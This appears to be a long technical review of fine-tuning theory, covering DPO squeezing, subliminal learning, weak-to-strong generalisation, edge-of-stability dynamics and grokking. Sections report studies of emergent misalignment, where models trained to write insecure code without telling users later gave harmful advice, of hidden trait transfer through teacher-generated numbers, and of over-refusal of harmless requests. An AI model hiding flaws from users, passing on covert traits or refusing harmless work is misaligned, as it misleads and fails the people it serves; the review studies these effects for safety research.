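The failures fit this account. For sorting questions by type, the prompt was just a colon, which contains very little information about the task. The kernel scored 77.8% on it, against 93.2% for fine-tuning. When Malladi and colleagues replaced the missing-word format with a new output layer, the gap between the two methods grew to as much as 16 percentage points on tasks where it had been about three. The learning rate matters too. On a news-topic task the kernel did well, but the most accurate runs with Adam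 (an optimiser that rescales each weight's updates) used a large learning rate and were not kernel-like.

The assumption most likely to fail in a production model is that the task is already nearly solved. Developers often fine-tune to teach a model something it does badly, and they use far more than a few dozen examples. All of this evidence comes from classification with one small model.

### Following a single step

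$K$ may change over the thousands of steps in a real run. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) therefore makes a weaker assumption than a fixed kernel: the relative influence of one example on the others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning.

Their formula predicts probabilities over a whole vocabulary. Let $z(x)$ be the network's logits, the scores it gives to each possible next token, and let $\pi$ be the probabilities that the softmax function makes from them. For a training example $(x_u,y_u)$, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is $G=\pi(x_u)-e_{y_u}$, where $e_{y_u}$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. A gradient step moves the weights by $-\eta\,\nabla z(x_u)^\top G$. This changes the logits on another input $x_o$ by $-\eta\,K(x_o,x_u)\,G$, where $K$ is now a matrix with one row and one column per token. Converting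 logits to log-probabilities adds a last factor:

$$\Delta\log\pi(x_o)\approx-\eta\,A(x_o)\,K(x_o,x_u)\,G(x_u,y_u)$$

The matrix $A=I-\mathbf 1\pi^\top$ subtracts the average change in the logits, since the probabilities must still add up to one. $G$ measures how wrong the model was on the training example, and $K$ measures how much the two inputs share. For whole responses, we sum these terms over the tokens.

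*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* reports 2025 measurements of the influence between new training examples and prior knowledge in models that handle both images and text. The measurements settled after a few dozen steps, which supports the stability assumption.

### The squeezing effect

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way to train a language model on human preferences. It trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. DPO raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, so part of its gradient lowers the rejected response's probability.

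If only that downward push is applied, to a single rejected token, and $K$ is the identity matrix, every other token's logit rises by $\eta$ times that token's current probability. The most likely of these other tokens therefore gets the largest increase. The table shows one large step with $\eta=1$.

| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model's favourite | 80% | 89.0% |
| Second choice | 15% | 8.7% |
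| Third choice | 4% | 2.1% |
| Rejected | 1% | 0.2% |

The rejected token's probability falls by less than one percentage point, but the most likely token's probability rises by nine. Most of that gain comes from tokens that were not rejected. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove for logistic regression that the most likely token always gains probability, and show that the effect is worse when the rejected token is already unlikely. If the rejected token had been the most likely one, the same step would have raised the probabilities of the other three.

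DPO also pushes the chosen response up, which complicates the prediction. At the first token where the two responses differ, the same text precedes both, so the pushes on the logits of all tokens other than those two cancel exactly. At later tokens the cancellation is incomplete because the preceding texts differ. The full effect therefore depends on kernels that the simple proof leaves out, as Ren and Sutherland acknowledge.

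They tested the account on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights, using 5,000 preference pairs. During ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses, similar responses first became more likely and later less likely, as the formula suggests. The models also became more likely to answer one question with a good answer to a different question from the training set. This may explain why fine-tuning strengthens some hallucinations.

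During DPO, every response Ren and Sutherland tracked became less likely, including the chosen ones. Other researchers had already reported this puzzling fall, so checking where the probability went was more informative. At each position in the chosen response, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of whichever token was most likely at that point in training. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. This supports the theory's prediction that the total would rise, although the theory did not predict by how much.

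They also derived a non-obvious remedy. If squeezing is worst when rejected responses are unlikely, then training on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO should help. Before DPO, ChatGPT judged a model trained this way slightly worse than the standard one. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude 3. This result is better evidence for the theory than the explanation of the fall, because they derived the remedy from the theory and it then worked.

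Later papers attribute squeezing to the same cause but describe it differently. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces squeezing in vision-language models to "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already assigns low probability. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to errors that grow fastest in directions where the loss is sharply curved, and proposes an optimiser that avoids those directions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the step formula to a problem in safety training, over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. It considers only the first token of the reply because earlier work found that this token largely determines whether a model behaves safely.

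The analysis assumes a fixed set of responses, which is the first assumption to fail in production. Many developers now train on responses that the model has just written. The model rarely assigns these low probability, so squeezing should be weaker. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the training responses change at every iteration and the effective learning rate differs from token to token. The simple picture of a stable influence between fixed examples is much harder to apply to GRPO.

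### Why a student can inherit a trait from numbers

Developers also fine-tune models on text that other models wrote. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that this can pass on traits with no visible connection to the text, which they called subliminal learning. They prompted a teacher model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. When they fine-tuned a copy of the same base model on those numbers, it came to prefer owls too.

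Their theorem uses the same first-order expansion. Let the student start at $\theta_0$ and the teacher at $\theta_0+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input $x$, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $\nabla f(x)\cdot\Delta$. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\Delta_S=\eta\,(\nabla f(x)\cdot\Delta)\,\nabla f(x)$, and

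$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta=\eta\,\big(\nabla f(x)\cdot\Delta\big)^2\ \ge\ 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input. If $\Delta$ came from a gradient step that reduced a loss that measures the trait, then to first order the student's step also reduces that loss or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the model is $f(x)=\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ and the teacher's trait is a higher output on $(0,1)$, produced by raising $\theta_2$ by 0.1. The student trains only on the input $(1,1)$, where the teacher's output is 0.1 higher than its own. With $\eta=0.5$, both of the student's weights rise by 0.05. This moves its output on $(0,1)$ halfway to the teacher's, although it never trained on that input.

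A second student starts with $\theta_1$ higher by 0.3. On $(1,1)$ the teacher's output is 0.2 lower than this student's, so training lowers both weights by 0.1, which moves the student's output on $(0,1)$ away from the teacher's. When the two models don't share a starting point, the initial difference between them can affect the student's update more than the trait does.

Small image classifiers behave much as the theorem suggests. In this version of the experiment, the networks have extra outputs that play no part in recognising digits, and the student learns to imitate only the teacher's extra outputs. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports that students with the same initial weights as the teacher reached 75.2% accuracy on digits, while those with different initial weights reached 9.5%, about chance. The paper also predicted that too few extra outputs would limit the transfer, and accuracy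 rose sharply as their number grew from one to ten.

The theorem covers only one step, and the inner product could be too small to matter. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) measured whether the imitation gradient also pointed towards better digit recognition throughout training on a similar digit task. The gradient did so on 78% of steps, but the average cosine between the two directions was only 0.0075, which is almost perpendicular. Final accuracy averaged 55% and ranged from 26% to 76% between runs. A tiny bias can add up to a large effect over many steps, but the theorem doesn't predict how large.

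### Language models with different starting points

The theorem shows that a shared starting point is sufficient for transfer, but does not show that it is necessary. Many readers concluded that it was necessary because Cloud and colleagues found no transfer through numbers between independently initialised language models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested necessity directly, using models from the Pythia and OLMo families that differ in known ways.

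They compared students trained on a biased teacher's numbers with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table gives the share of students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control did, and the median increase, in percentage points, in that preference among those students. "Data" means the order of the pretraining data for Pythia and the choice of dataset for OLMo.

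| Teacher and student | Pythia share | Pythia increase | OLMo share | OLMo increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same initial weights, different data | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different initial weights, same data | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Only the top row meets the theorem's conditions, because the starting point that matters is the weights when fine-tuning begins. Transfer is much stronger in that row, but statistical tests also detected it in every other row. Some of the Pythia results came after long training that damaged the students' general language ability, so transfer may be weaker in practice than those results suggest.

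Part of the signal seems to lie in how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the frequencies the teacher used, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, and OLMo students acquired 5% to 36%. Earlier experiments on larger, instruction-tuned models found that shuffling the numbers largely destroyed the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains that fragility by treating the teacher as roughly a random network, so that only a student with the same structure can recover the trait from its outputs. That explanation fits the earlier results better than the Pythia results.

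Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction $BA$ to each weight matrix. At rank 8, the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 66,000 weights instead of 17 million. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9% before training to 50.4% at rank 32, but was only 10.3% at rank 512. Full fine-tuning produced no effect. Removing the system prompt used in training cut the rank-32 share from 50.4% to 12.9%.

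These results do not fit easily with the near-linear picture. Malladi and colleagues proved that when ordinary gradient descent is kernel-like, LoRA with a large enough rank hardly changes the kernel. Raising the rank further should make little difference. Either these runs were not near-linear, or Adam differs enough from ordinary gradient descent to change the outcome. Tang and colleagues found transfer with full fine-tuning and plain SGD in a 160-million-weight Pythia model, so transfer does not always require LoRA or Adam.

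In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher roughly like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. They argue that the student learns a similar vector, so a trait should transfer only if its vector can change the untrained model's preferences.

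Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B, the strength of steering's effect before training had a correlation of 0.75 with the preference the student later acquired. Preferences for the four animals on which steering had no effect did not transfer. This forecast is useful because it can be made without training a student. In Pythia, however, Tang and colleagues found that the teacher's own preference, which is easier to measure, explained most of the association.

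In production, the student usually takes thousands of steps and often starts from different weights than the teacher, so the theorem doesn't apply, but this is no reason to expect safety. In on-policy distillation, the student writes text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues found transfer with this method in 26 of 30 pairings of different models.

### Students that outperform their teachers

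Alignment researchers also worry about the opposite case, in which a weak supervisor has to train a stronger model, as humans may soon have to do. In 2023 Burns and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning GPT-4 on labels from GPT-2. GPT-4 then predicted the true labels more accurately than GPT-2 did, though less accurately than when it was fine-tuned on the true labels.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) uses geometry to prove a bound on this improvement. Each function is treated as a point, and the squared distance between two functions is their average squared difference over the data. The weak teacher is $w$, the truth is $g$, and $V$ is the set of functions the student can learn. Training on the teacher's labels gives the student $s$, the point in $V$ closest to $w$.

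The proof assumes that $V$ is convex, so any weighted average of two functions in $V$ is also in $V$. It also assumes realisability, which means that the truth $g$ is in $V$. If we move from $s$ a little way towards $g$, convexity keeps us inside $V$, and we can't get any closer to $w$ because $s$ was already the closest point. The directions from $s$ to $g$ and from $s$ to $w$ therefore form an angle of at least 90 degrees:

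$$\mathbb E\big[(g-s)(w-s)\big]\le0$$

Expanding the teacher's error gives

$$\mathbb E(w-g)^2=\mathbb E(s-g)^2+\mathbb E(w-s)^2-2\,\mathbb E\big[(g-s)(w-s)\big]$$

The last term can't reduce the total, so the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the disagreement between the two models. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15.

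The student improves on its teacher because it cannot reproduce mistakes that lie outside $V$, but it copies any mistake it can represent. If the student is flexible enough to imitate its teacher exactly, their disagreement is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

Charikar and colleagues tested the bound on synthetic data and on predicting molecular properties. In both, they trained only a final linear layer on top of fixed internal features. The improvement was almost exactly equal to the disagreement, a closer match than the inequality guarantees. This is because when $V$ contains all linear combinations of its functions, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the bound becomes an equality, apart from errors due to finite data and an imperfect $V$.

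Those errors are visible in one of the molecular datasets. For the best teacher, the ideal formula gives a student error of 0.90, but the measured error was 1.07. The measured error was higher than the ideal value for all eight teachers, by between 0.04 and 0.17. The formula still identified the best student. However, using it this way requires knowing each teacher's true error, which is unknown when no human can check the answers.

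The assumption of realisability is also hard to drop. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the strong and weak models, the disagreement measured how much worse the student was than its teacher. The same reversal happened when both models had very little pretraining data, because the larger network then learned worse features than the smaller one. So a powerful model's disagreement with its human supervisors doesn't by itself show which side is right.

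Convexity holds when developers train only the last layer, but they usually train the whole network or a LoRA correction. It would hold approximately if fine-tuning were near-linear, since functions that are linear in the weights form a convex set. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with the cross-entropy loss. It also relaxes the convexity requirement by letting the student be a weighted average of $k$ strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as $k$ grows. Both versions still need a student that can represent the truth better than it can represent the teacher's mistakes.

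### Emergent misalignment

These results explain how training on one thing can change another, but nobody used them to predict the most worrying example so far. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws and not disclose them to the user. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving harmful advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

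According to the step formula, training on insecure code will change the answer to a question about relationships if the kernel between the code and the question is large in the relevant directions. To predict the effect, someone would have had to choose that question in advance and measure the kernel.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activations on an evaluation question, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. This held for the activations of both the pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the activations in similar directions for training and evaluation prompts, as we would expect if the two share much of their kernel.

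These findings suggest that a developer could screen a list of questions before fine-tuning and flag those most likely to draw misaligned answers. The predictor still has to learn from alignment scores, and a new kind of harmful data might change the pattern. Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning schedule to see whether training could reach an equally good fit without the broad misbehaviour. They found no strong examples, so the problem may not be specific to one training path, but their limited search can't rule out a better solution.

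*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) connects emergent misalignment with subliminal learning. It predicts that in on-policy distillation, the student should pick up the teacher's bad behaviour mainly where the student already tends to behave that way, whereas a student trained on the teacher's own text could acquire a wider range of bad behaviour. The same reasoning applies to repair, and the paper sets out to test whether harmless data from an aligned teacher can undo a student's misalignment.

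There is not yet a theorem about emergent misalignment whose assumptions a developer could check. The step formula comes closest, but production fine-tuning mixes many datasets and runs long enough to change how examples influence one another. The developer also doesn't know which future conversations to measure.

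## How to test a theoretical prediction by experiment

The step formula can be made to fit emergent misalignment after the fact, but it could probably have been made to fit the opposite result too. A theory deserves more trust when it correctly predicts a result that could have turned out otherwise. But it is easy to design a test that a false theory would pass.

### The procedure

1. Before the run, write down the predicted quantity, how you will measure it and the largest error you will accept. The 2022 alignment agenda *Science of Deep Learning* asks for hypotheses precise enough that two people could agree in advance on what would settle them.
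2. Count the fitted parameters. A formula with two adjustable constants can usually match any two measurements, so only a third measurement tests it. Rawal and DeWeese handled this well when they fitted their constants at one initial scale and predicted the escape times at others.
3. Check the assumptions separately from the conclusion. Two errors can cancel and give the right number. A prediction of test error for lazy networks, for example, should come with a measurement of how far the weights moved.
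4. Change one setting that should matter according to the theory and one that should not. An effect where the theory implies none is also a failure.
5. Compare the theory with a rival and with a simple baseline, at a point where they disagree. If the loss changes by 1% over the next thousand steps, "the loss will stay the same" is also accurate to within 1%.
6. Repeat the run over random seeds and network sizes. An effect that occurs in 3% of runs will be absent from a set of ten about three times in four.
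7. Push the settings until the prediction fails, and report where that happens. A developer needs to know this boundary more than they need another success inside it.

### A prediction with no fitted parameter

The rule that full-batch gradient descent holds the largest curvature of the loss near $2/\eta$ is a good case to test, because the engineer chooses the learning rate $\eta$ and no parameters need to be fitted. For $\eta=0.02$, the predicted curvature is 100.

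On a quadratic loss with curvature $S$, each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta S$. With $\eta = 0.02$ and $S = 105$, this factor is −1.1, so each step jumps to the other side of the minimum and lands 10% farther away. After 50 steps the distance is about 117 times larger, and training diverges.

Real networks don't usually diverge, because their curvature changes as the weights move. The following loss has two weights and shows the mechanism:

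$$L(x,y)=\tfrac12yx^2-\tfrac12y$$

The curvature along $x$ is $y$, and the second term pushes $y$ upwards. With $\eta=0.02$, each step multiplies $x$ by $1-0.02y$ and adds $0.01(1-x^2)$ to $y$. While $x$ is tiny, $y$ rises by about 0.01 per step. Suppose $x$ is 0.001 when $y$ passes 100. From then on, $x$ flips sign and grows in magnitude at every step, reaching a magnitude of 1 after about 265 steps, when $y$ is about 102.5. Once $x^2$ exceeds 1, $y$ starts to fall. When $y$ is below 100, the oscillation shrinks, and eventually $y$ rises again. The oscillation lowers the curvature, which a quadratic approximation misses because it treats the curvature as fixed.

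*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) measured this in real networks. The main example was a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. At a learning rate of 0.01, the curvature rose to 200 and the weights began to oscillate. About 215 steps later the loss spiked, then kept falling unevenly. The curvature stayed barely above the threshold with squared error, and slightly but visibly above it with cross-entropy. The pattern recurred in eleven architectures trained on the same images and in a transformer trained on text.

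They also changed the settings that should matter. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run, the curvature immediately started rising again and stopped at the new threshold. Momentum gives an even better test, because its two common forms move the threshold in opposite directions. For a momentum parameter $\beta$, the thresholds are

$$\frac{2+2\beta}{\eta}\ \ \text{(Polyak)},\qquad \frac{1}{\eta}\cdot\frac{2+2\beta}{1+2\beta}\ \ \text{(Nesterov)}$$

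With $\eta=0.01$ and $\beta=0.9$, the predicted curvature limits are 380 for Polyak momentum and about 136 for Nesterov momentum, compared with 200 without momentum. For several values of $\beta$, the curvature rose to the predicted value and then levelled off.

For one standard image network, a VGG, the curvature would not have levelled off near the threshold on its own. Cohen and colleagues followed the path that training takes with extremely small steps, and the curvature rose from about 6 to 2,228. Gradient descent would have needed a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps to stay below the threshold throughout. At a learning rate of 0.16, where the threshold is only 12.5, it finished in 329 steps.

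Cohen and colleagues list exceptions to the prediction. In shallow or very wide networks, or on easy data, the curvature may never reach $2/\eta$. With cross-entropy it often drops near the end of training, and with ReLU units it can level off slightly early. The most important exception for developers is SGD with small batches, where the curvature doesn't always settle and no formula gives its level from the settings alone, though large learning rates and small batches still lower it.

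A careful forecast for $\eta=0.02$ might specify full batches, smooth activations, squared error and a task hard enough to push the curvature past 100. It might then predict that the curvature will average between 95 and 110 after reaching that threshold. In *Edge Flow*, Marion (2026) used this learning rate to train a small convolutional network. The three largest curvatures reached 100 one after another, then oscillated around it by decreasing amounts.

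### From one number to a whole trajectory

Knowing the largest curvature does not tell us where the weights go. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, predict this too, by averaging out the fast oscillation and following the slow path that remains. When the weights oscillate in one direction, this central flow is

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\Big[\nabla L(w)+\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\Big],\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{2\,\langle\nabla S,-\nabla L\rangle}{\|\nabla S\|^2}$$

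Here $S$ is the largest curvature and $\sigma^2$ is the average squared size of the oscillation. The formula for $\sigma^2$ gives the only value at which the oscillation lowers the curvature exactly as fast as the curvature would otherwise rise.

In the two-weight example $S=y$, so $\nabla S$ has length 1. The slope pushes $y$ up at a rate of ½, which gives $\sigma^2=1$. We can check this directly, because each step adds $0.01(1-x^2)$ to $y$. If $y$ returns to the same value after a full cycle, the average of $x^2$ over that cycle must be 1.

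The size of the oscillation also predicts how far the smoothed training loss lies above the loss on the central path. The gap is $\sigma^2/\eta$ when the oscillation is along one direction. If $\sigma^2$ is 0.001 and $\eta$ is 0.02, the gap is 0.05.

Cohen and colleagues ran gradient descent and its central flow from the same initial weights, with gradient flow as the baseline. They used six architectures, including a vision transformer, an LSTM and a Mamba sequence model, on a subset of CIFAR-10 or a synthetic sorting task. The central flow generally stayed close to the gradient descent weights, and much closer than gradient flow did. It also matched the smoothed loss curve and the size of the oscillations, with no constants fitted to the measured trajectory. However, simulating the flow takes much more compute than training the network, so it is useful for testing our understanding of training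 but impractical for forecasting.

They also looked for cases where the central flow fails. The error grows faster at higher learning rates, and very large spikes can make the real trajectory diverge from the predicted one. The predictions also became less accurate as they gradually changed a smooth activation function into ReLU. The method does not yet cover small batches or momentum. Its derivation was heuristic. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) recovers the central flow as a formal limit of gradient descent, but describes the results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence.

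Edge Flow, Marion's rival to the central flow, has a separate equation for the oscillation. The oscillation's size $x$ changes at the rate $(S-2/\eta)\,x$, where $S$ is the curvature, so it responds to the curvature with a delay. On the convolutional network, both models predicted the loss well and stayed closer to each other than to gradient descent, so that comparison can't show which is better. The models are easier to tell apart when the curvature first reaches the threshold of 100. Under gradient descent, the curvature overshoots 100 and oscillates around it. Edge Flow reproduces this, while the central flow holds the curvature at exactly 100.

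That is an advantage for Edge Flow, but the frequency of its oscillations depends on a minimum oscillation size and a numerical step size that the researcher can choose. The model also implies that a larger minimum oscillation size should shrink the first loss spike. Marion confirmed this in simulations of Edge Flow on a small network and suggests adding a little noise to real training, which would test the prediction more convincingly.

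### Predicting that a network will lose what it learned

A small network can learn addition on a clock face with 113 positions from a fraction of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon gets every training sum right but starts getting the others right only much later, without any new data. Power and colleagues reported this effect, called grokking, in 2021.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes grokking to competition between two internal mechanisms, or circuits. One forms quickly and memorises the training sums, while the other forms slowly and computes the answer in a way that generalises. The generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning it produces equally large logits from smaller weights. Weight decay adds a penalty of $\tfrac12\alpha\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, so once both circuits exist, training can reduce the total by strengthening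 the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one.

A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so it should become less efficient as the dataset grows, while the generalising circuit should not. Suppose, for illustration, that the memorising circuit needs a squared norm of 0.5 per example and the generalising circuit needs 500 in total. With $D$ examples and weight decay of strength $\alpha$, the penalties are $0.25\alpha D$ and $250\alpha$, so the generalising circuit has the smaller penalty above 1,000 examples. This critical size should not depend on $\alpha$, which cancels out.

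The same argument implies that a network that has already grokked should go back to memorising if researchers continue training it on fewer examples than the critical size. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking, and as far as they knew, nobody had reported it. Networks often forget old material when they train on something new, but here the researchers would only remove examples. The theory also implied that test accuracy should drop sharply around the critical size, and that the drop should occur at the same size for every strength of weight decay.

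A separate experiment tested the assumption about efficiency. Networks trained on random labels can only memorise, because there is no pattern to generalise. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, while networks that relied almost entirely on the generalising circuit did not.

For its main test, *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* trained one-layer transformers on all 12,769 sums and then continued training on subsets. One set of runs used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494, with ten seeds for each. Test accuracy fell from 100% to near zero on small enough subsets, an effect called ungrokking, although the networks still got every training sum right. On intermediate subsets it ended in between. The strength of weight decay made almost no difference to how test accuracy varied with subset size. Ungrokking also appeared in many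 of nine additional tasks, and in most of them weight decay did not change the subset size at which it occurred.

This is among the best tests of a theory of learning so far, because the theory predicted a surprising result before experiments showed it. The success is only qualitative, though, since the theory doesn't give a value for the critical size.

A second new prediction was that a network trained from scratch near the critical size might end up with a mixture of both circuits and generalise only partially. This prediction was weaker because the theory also allowed one circuit to dominate completely, so a failure to find mixtures would not have refuted it. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples and found at least six clear cases, including one that ended at 83% accuracy.

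The two experiments also gave different critical sizes. A network trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 examples, but networks that had already grokked kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. If only the circuits' efficiencies mattered, the starting point should make no difference. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because initialisation and training affect which circuits a network finds.

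### Rival explanations of grokking

Varma and colleagues also describe several competing accounts. They advocate one of them, so supporters of the others may describe those accounts differently.

| Explanation | Why generalisation comes late | Evidence for or against |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit efficiency | The cheaper, generalising circuit forms slowly | Predicted ungrokking, but grokking can occur without weight decay |
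| Slingshots | Spikes in the loss move the network to a new solution | Most of the modular-arithmetic runs had no such spikes |
| Representation learning | The network must find the right structured representation, which takes enough data | Fits a simple non-modular addition task, but does not explain partial generalisation |
| Large initial weights | The network memorises quickly, and regularisation then takes time to shrink the weights | Produces grokking on non-algorithmic tasks, and is compatible with circuit efficiency |
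| Random walk | Training drifts among equally good solutions until it reaches one that generalises | Ungrokking may not rule it out, since more solutions fit a smaller dataset |

The most serious problem for the efficiency account is that grokking also happens without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has its own bias towards efficient circuits, which adds to the effect of weight decay. This would explain why grokking takes longer as weight decay gets weaker. The suggestion is plausible, but they proposed it to deal with a known exception, so a new prediction is needed to test it. They also don't explain why the generalising circuit forms slowly, or why the delay before grokking grows so steeply as the dataset shrinks.

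### Measures of generalisation

Theories of generalisation did much worse when researchers tested many of them together. Theorists had proposed dozens of complexity measures, which are numbers computed from a trained network, such as the size of its weights or the sharpness of its minimum. They predicted that networks with lower values would generalise better.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared over 40 measures for predicting generalization across more than 10,000 trained convolutional networks. All the networks were trained to the same training loss, so a measure could not succeed just by tracking that loss. Many measures based on the size of the weights did poorly, and some ranked networks in the wrong order. Measures related to sharpness did best on average.

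An average score can hide a complete failure. If a measure is always right about nine kinds of change and always wrong about the tenth, it scores 90%, but a developer making the tenth kind of change gets the wrong answer every time. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) therefore reports each measure's worst case, and every measure tested failed completely for some change of settings.

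Later work has also made sharpness look less promising. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko et al., 2023) found that sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation and was more closely related to settings such as the learning rate. The edge of stability may be one reason, since halving the learning rate in full-batch training can double the final curvature, whatever happens to the test error. Cohen et al. (2021) stated that they were not claiming a connection between sharpness and generalisation.

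The local learning coefficient (LLC) needs the same scrutiny, because its estimates in Lau and colleagues' image experiments may partly reflect the learning rate. Comparing networks that differ only in random seed would help to rule this out. The test is stricter for the learning-curve formulas for kernel regression, because they predict the error itself instead of a ranking.

### How a test can mislead

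A formula chosen after the measurements are made may fit them perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose some quantity is 1, 2 and 4 at times 0, 1 and 2. Both $2^t$ and $1+\tfrac12t+\tfrac12t^2$ match all three values, but at time 10 they give 1,024 and 56. Researchers can detect this problem by fitting the formula to only the early measurements and checking its predictions against the later ones.

A measure can correlate with test error only because it follows the training loss. Over a single run, the training loss and test error fall while the weights grow, so almost any two of these will be strongly correlated. To see whether a measure helps predict test error once we know the training loss, we can compare networks that have the same training loss but different test errors. If the correlation disappears, the measure was only tracking the training loss.

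Measures also need to be tested on cases where the answer is known, as Lau and colleagues did for the local learning coefficient (LLC) with deep linear networks. Varma and colleagues had no such check for one of their measures. They estimated the generalising circuit's output from the trigonometric pattern it should produce, and attributed the rest to memorising. Both circuits give the right answer on training examples, so the method attributes some of the memorising circuit's output to the generalising one. They noticed large negative values for memorising, which probably come from this error, and warn that the measure is imperfect.

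The way a quantity is measured can also make a correct prediction look false. In some networks with batch normalisation, Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that the curvature at the weights levelled off below $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. When they measured it between one step's weights and the next, it levelled off just above $2/\eta$, as predicted.

Finally, researchers can choose a toy task because it gives the result they predicted. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed and rigorously analysed a simple function on which gradient descent ends with sharpness just below $2/\eta$. This is a good way to study a mechanism. But they point out that on other well-understood problems, such as matrix factorisation, the final sharpness is often further from $2/\eta$, so a researcher could get either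 answer by choosing the problem. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the tasks before seeing the results and reporting all of them.

Modular addition has a similar limitation. The explanation of its sudden jump requires one group of circuits that are inefficient but learned quickly and another that are efficient but learned slowly, with nothing in between. Varma and colleagues expect realistic models to contain many kinds of circuit, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, which vary widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned. In such a model, the same competition between circuits might produce gradual improvement instead of a jump.

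## Whether predictions from small models hold for large ones

Most of the networks in these experiments were tiny compared with the models that worry alignment researchers. The grokking experiments used one-layer transformers, for example, and the central flow tests used image networks trained on a few thousand pictures. A developer who wants to apply such a result to a frontier model needs a reason to believe that size doesn't change it. One possible reason is that networks approach a mathematical limit as they grow, and small and large ones both resemble it. Another is that a law measured over a range of sizes seems to continue beyond that range. A third is that the same behaviour appears in so many different systems that size is unlikely to matter.

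### Finite networks as approximations to infinite ones

Many theorists assume that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large ones. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis, by analogy with solving a differential equation on a computer. For example, if $dy/dt=y$ and $y=1$ at $t=0$, the exact value at $t=1$ is 2.718. Solving the equation numerically in ten steps gives 2.594, and using twenty steps gives 2.653. Because halving the step size roughly halves the error, we can extrapolate from these two answers to a much better one, 2.713. If width and depth act like the number of steps, we could extrapolate from small networks to large ones in a similar way.

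On this view, being finite usually makes a network worse, and engineers accept the loss in performance to save data, time, memory and compute. Simon and colleagues say that the hypothesis would be false if finite size brought a general benefit that nothing else could provide. One example would be if networks of moderate width generalised better than wider ones on many tasks, whatever learning rate, regularisation or training time the wider ones used. This would be hard to establish, because a defender of the hypothesis could always suggest another setting to try. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it.

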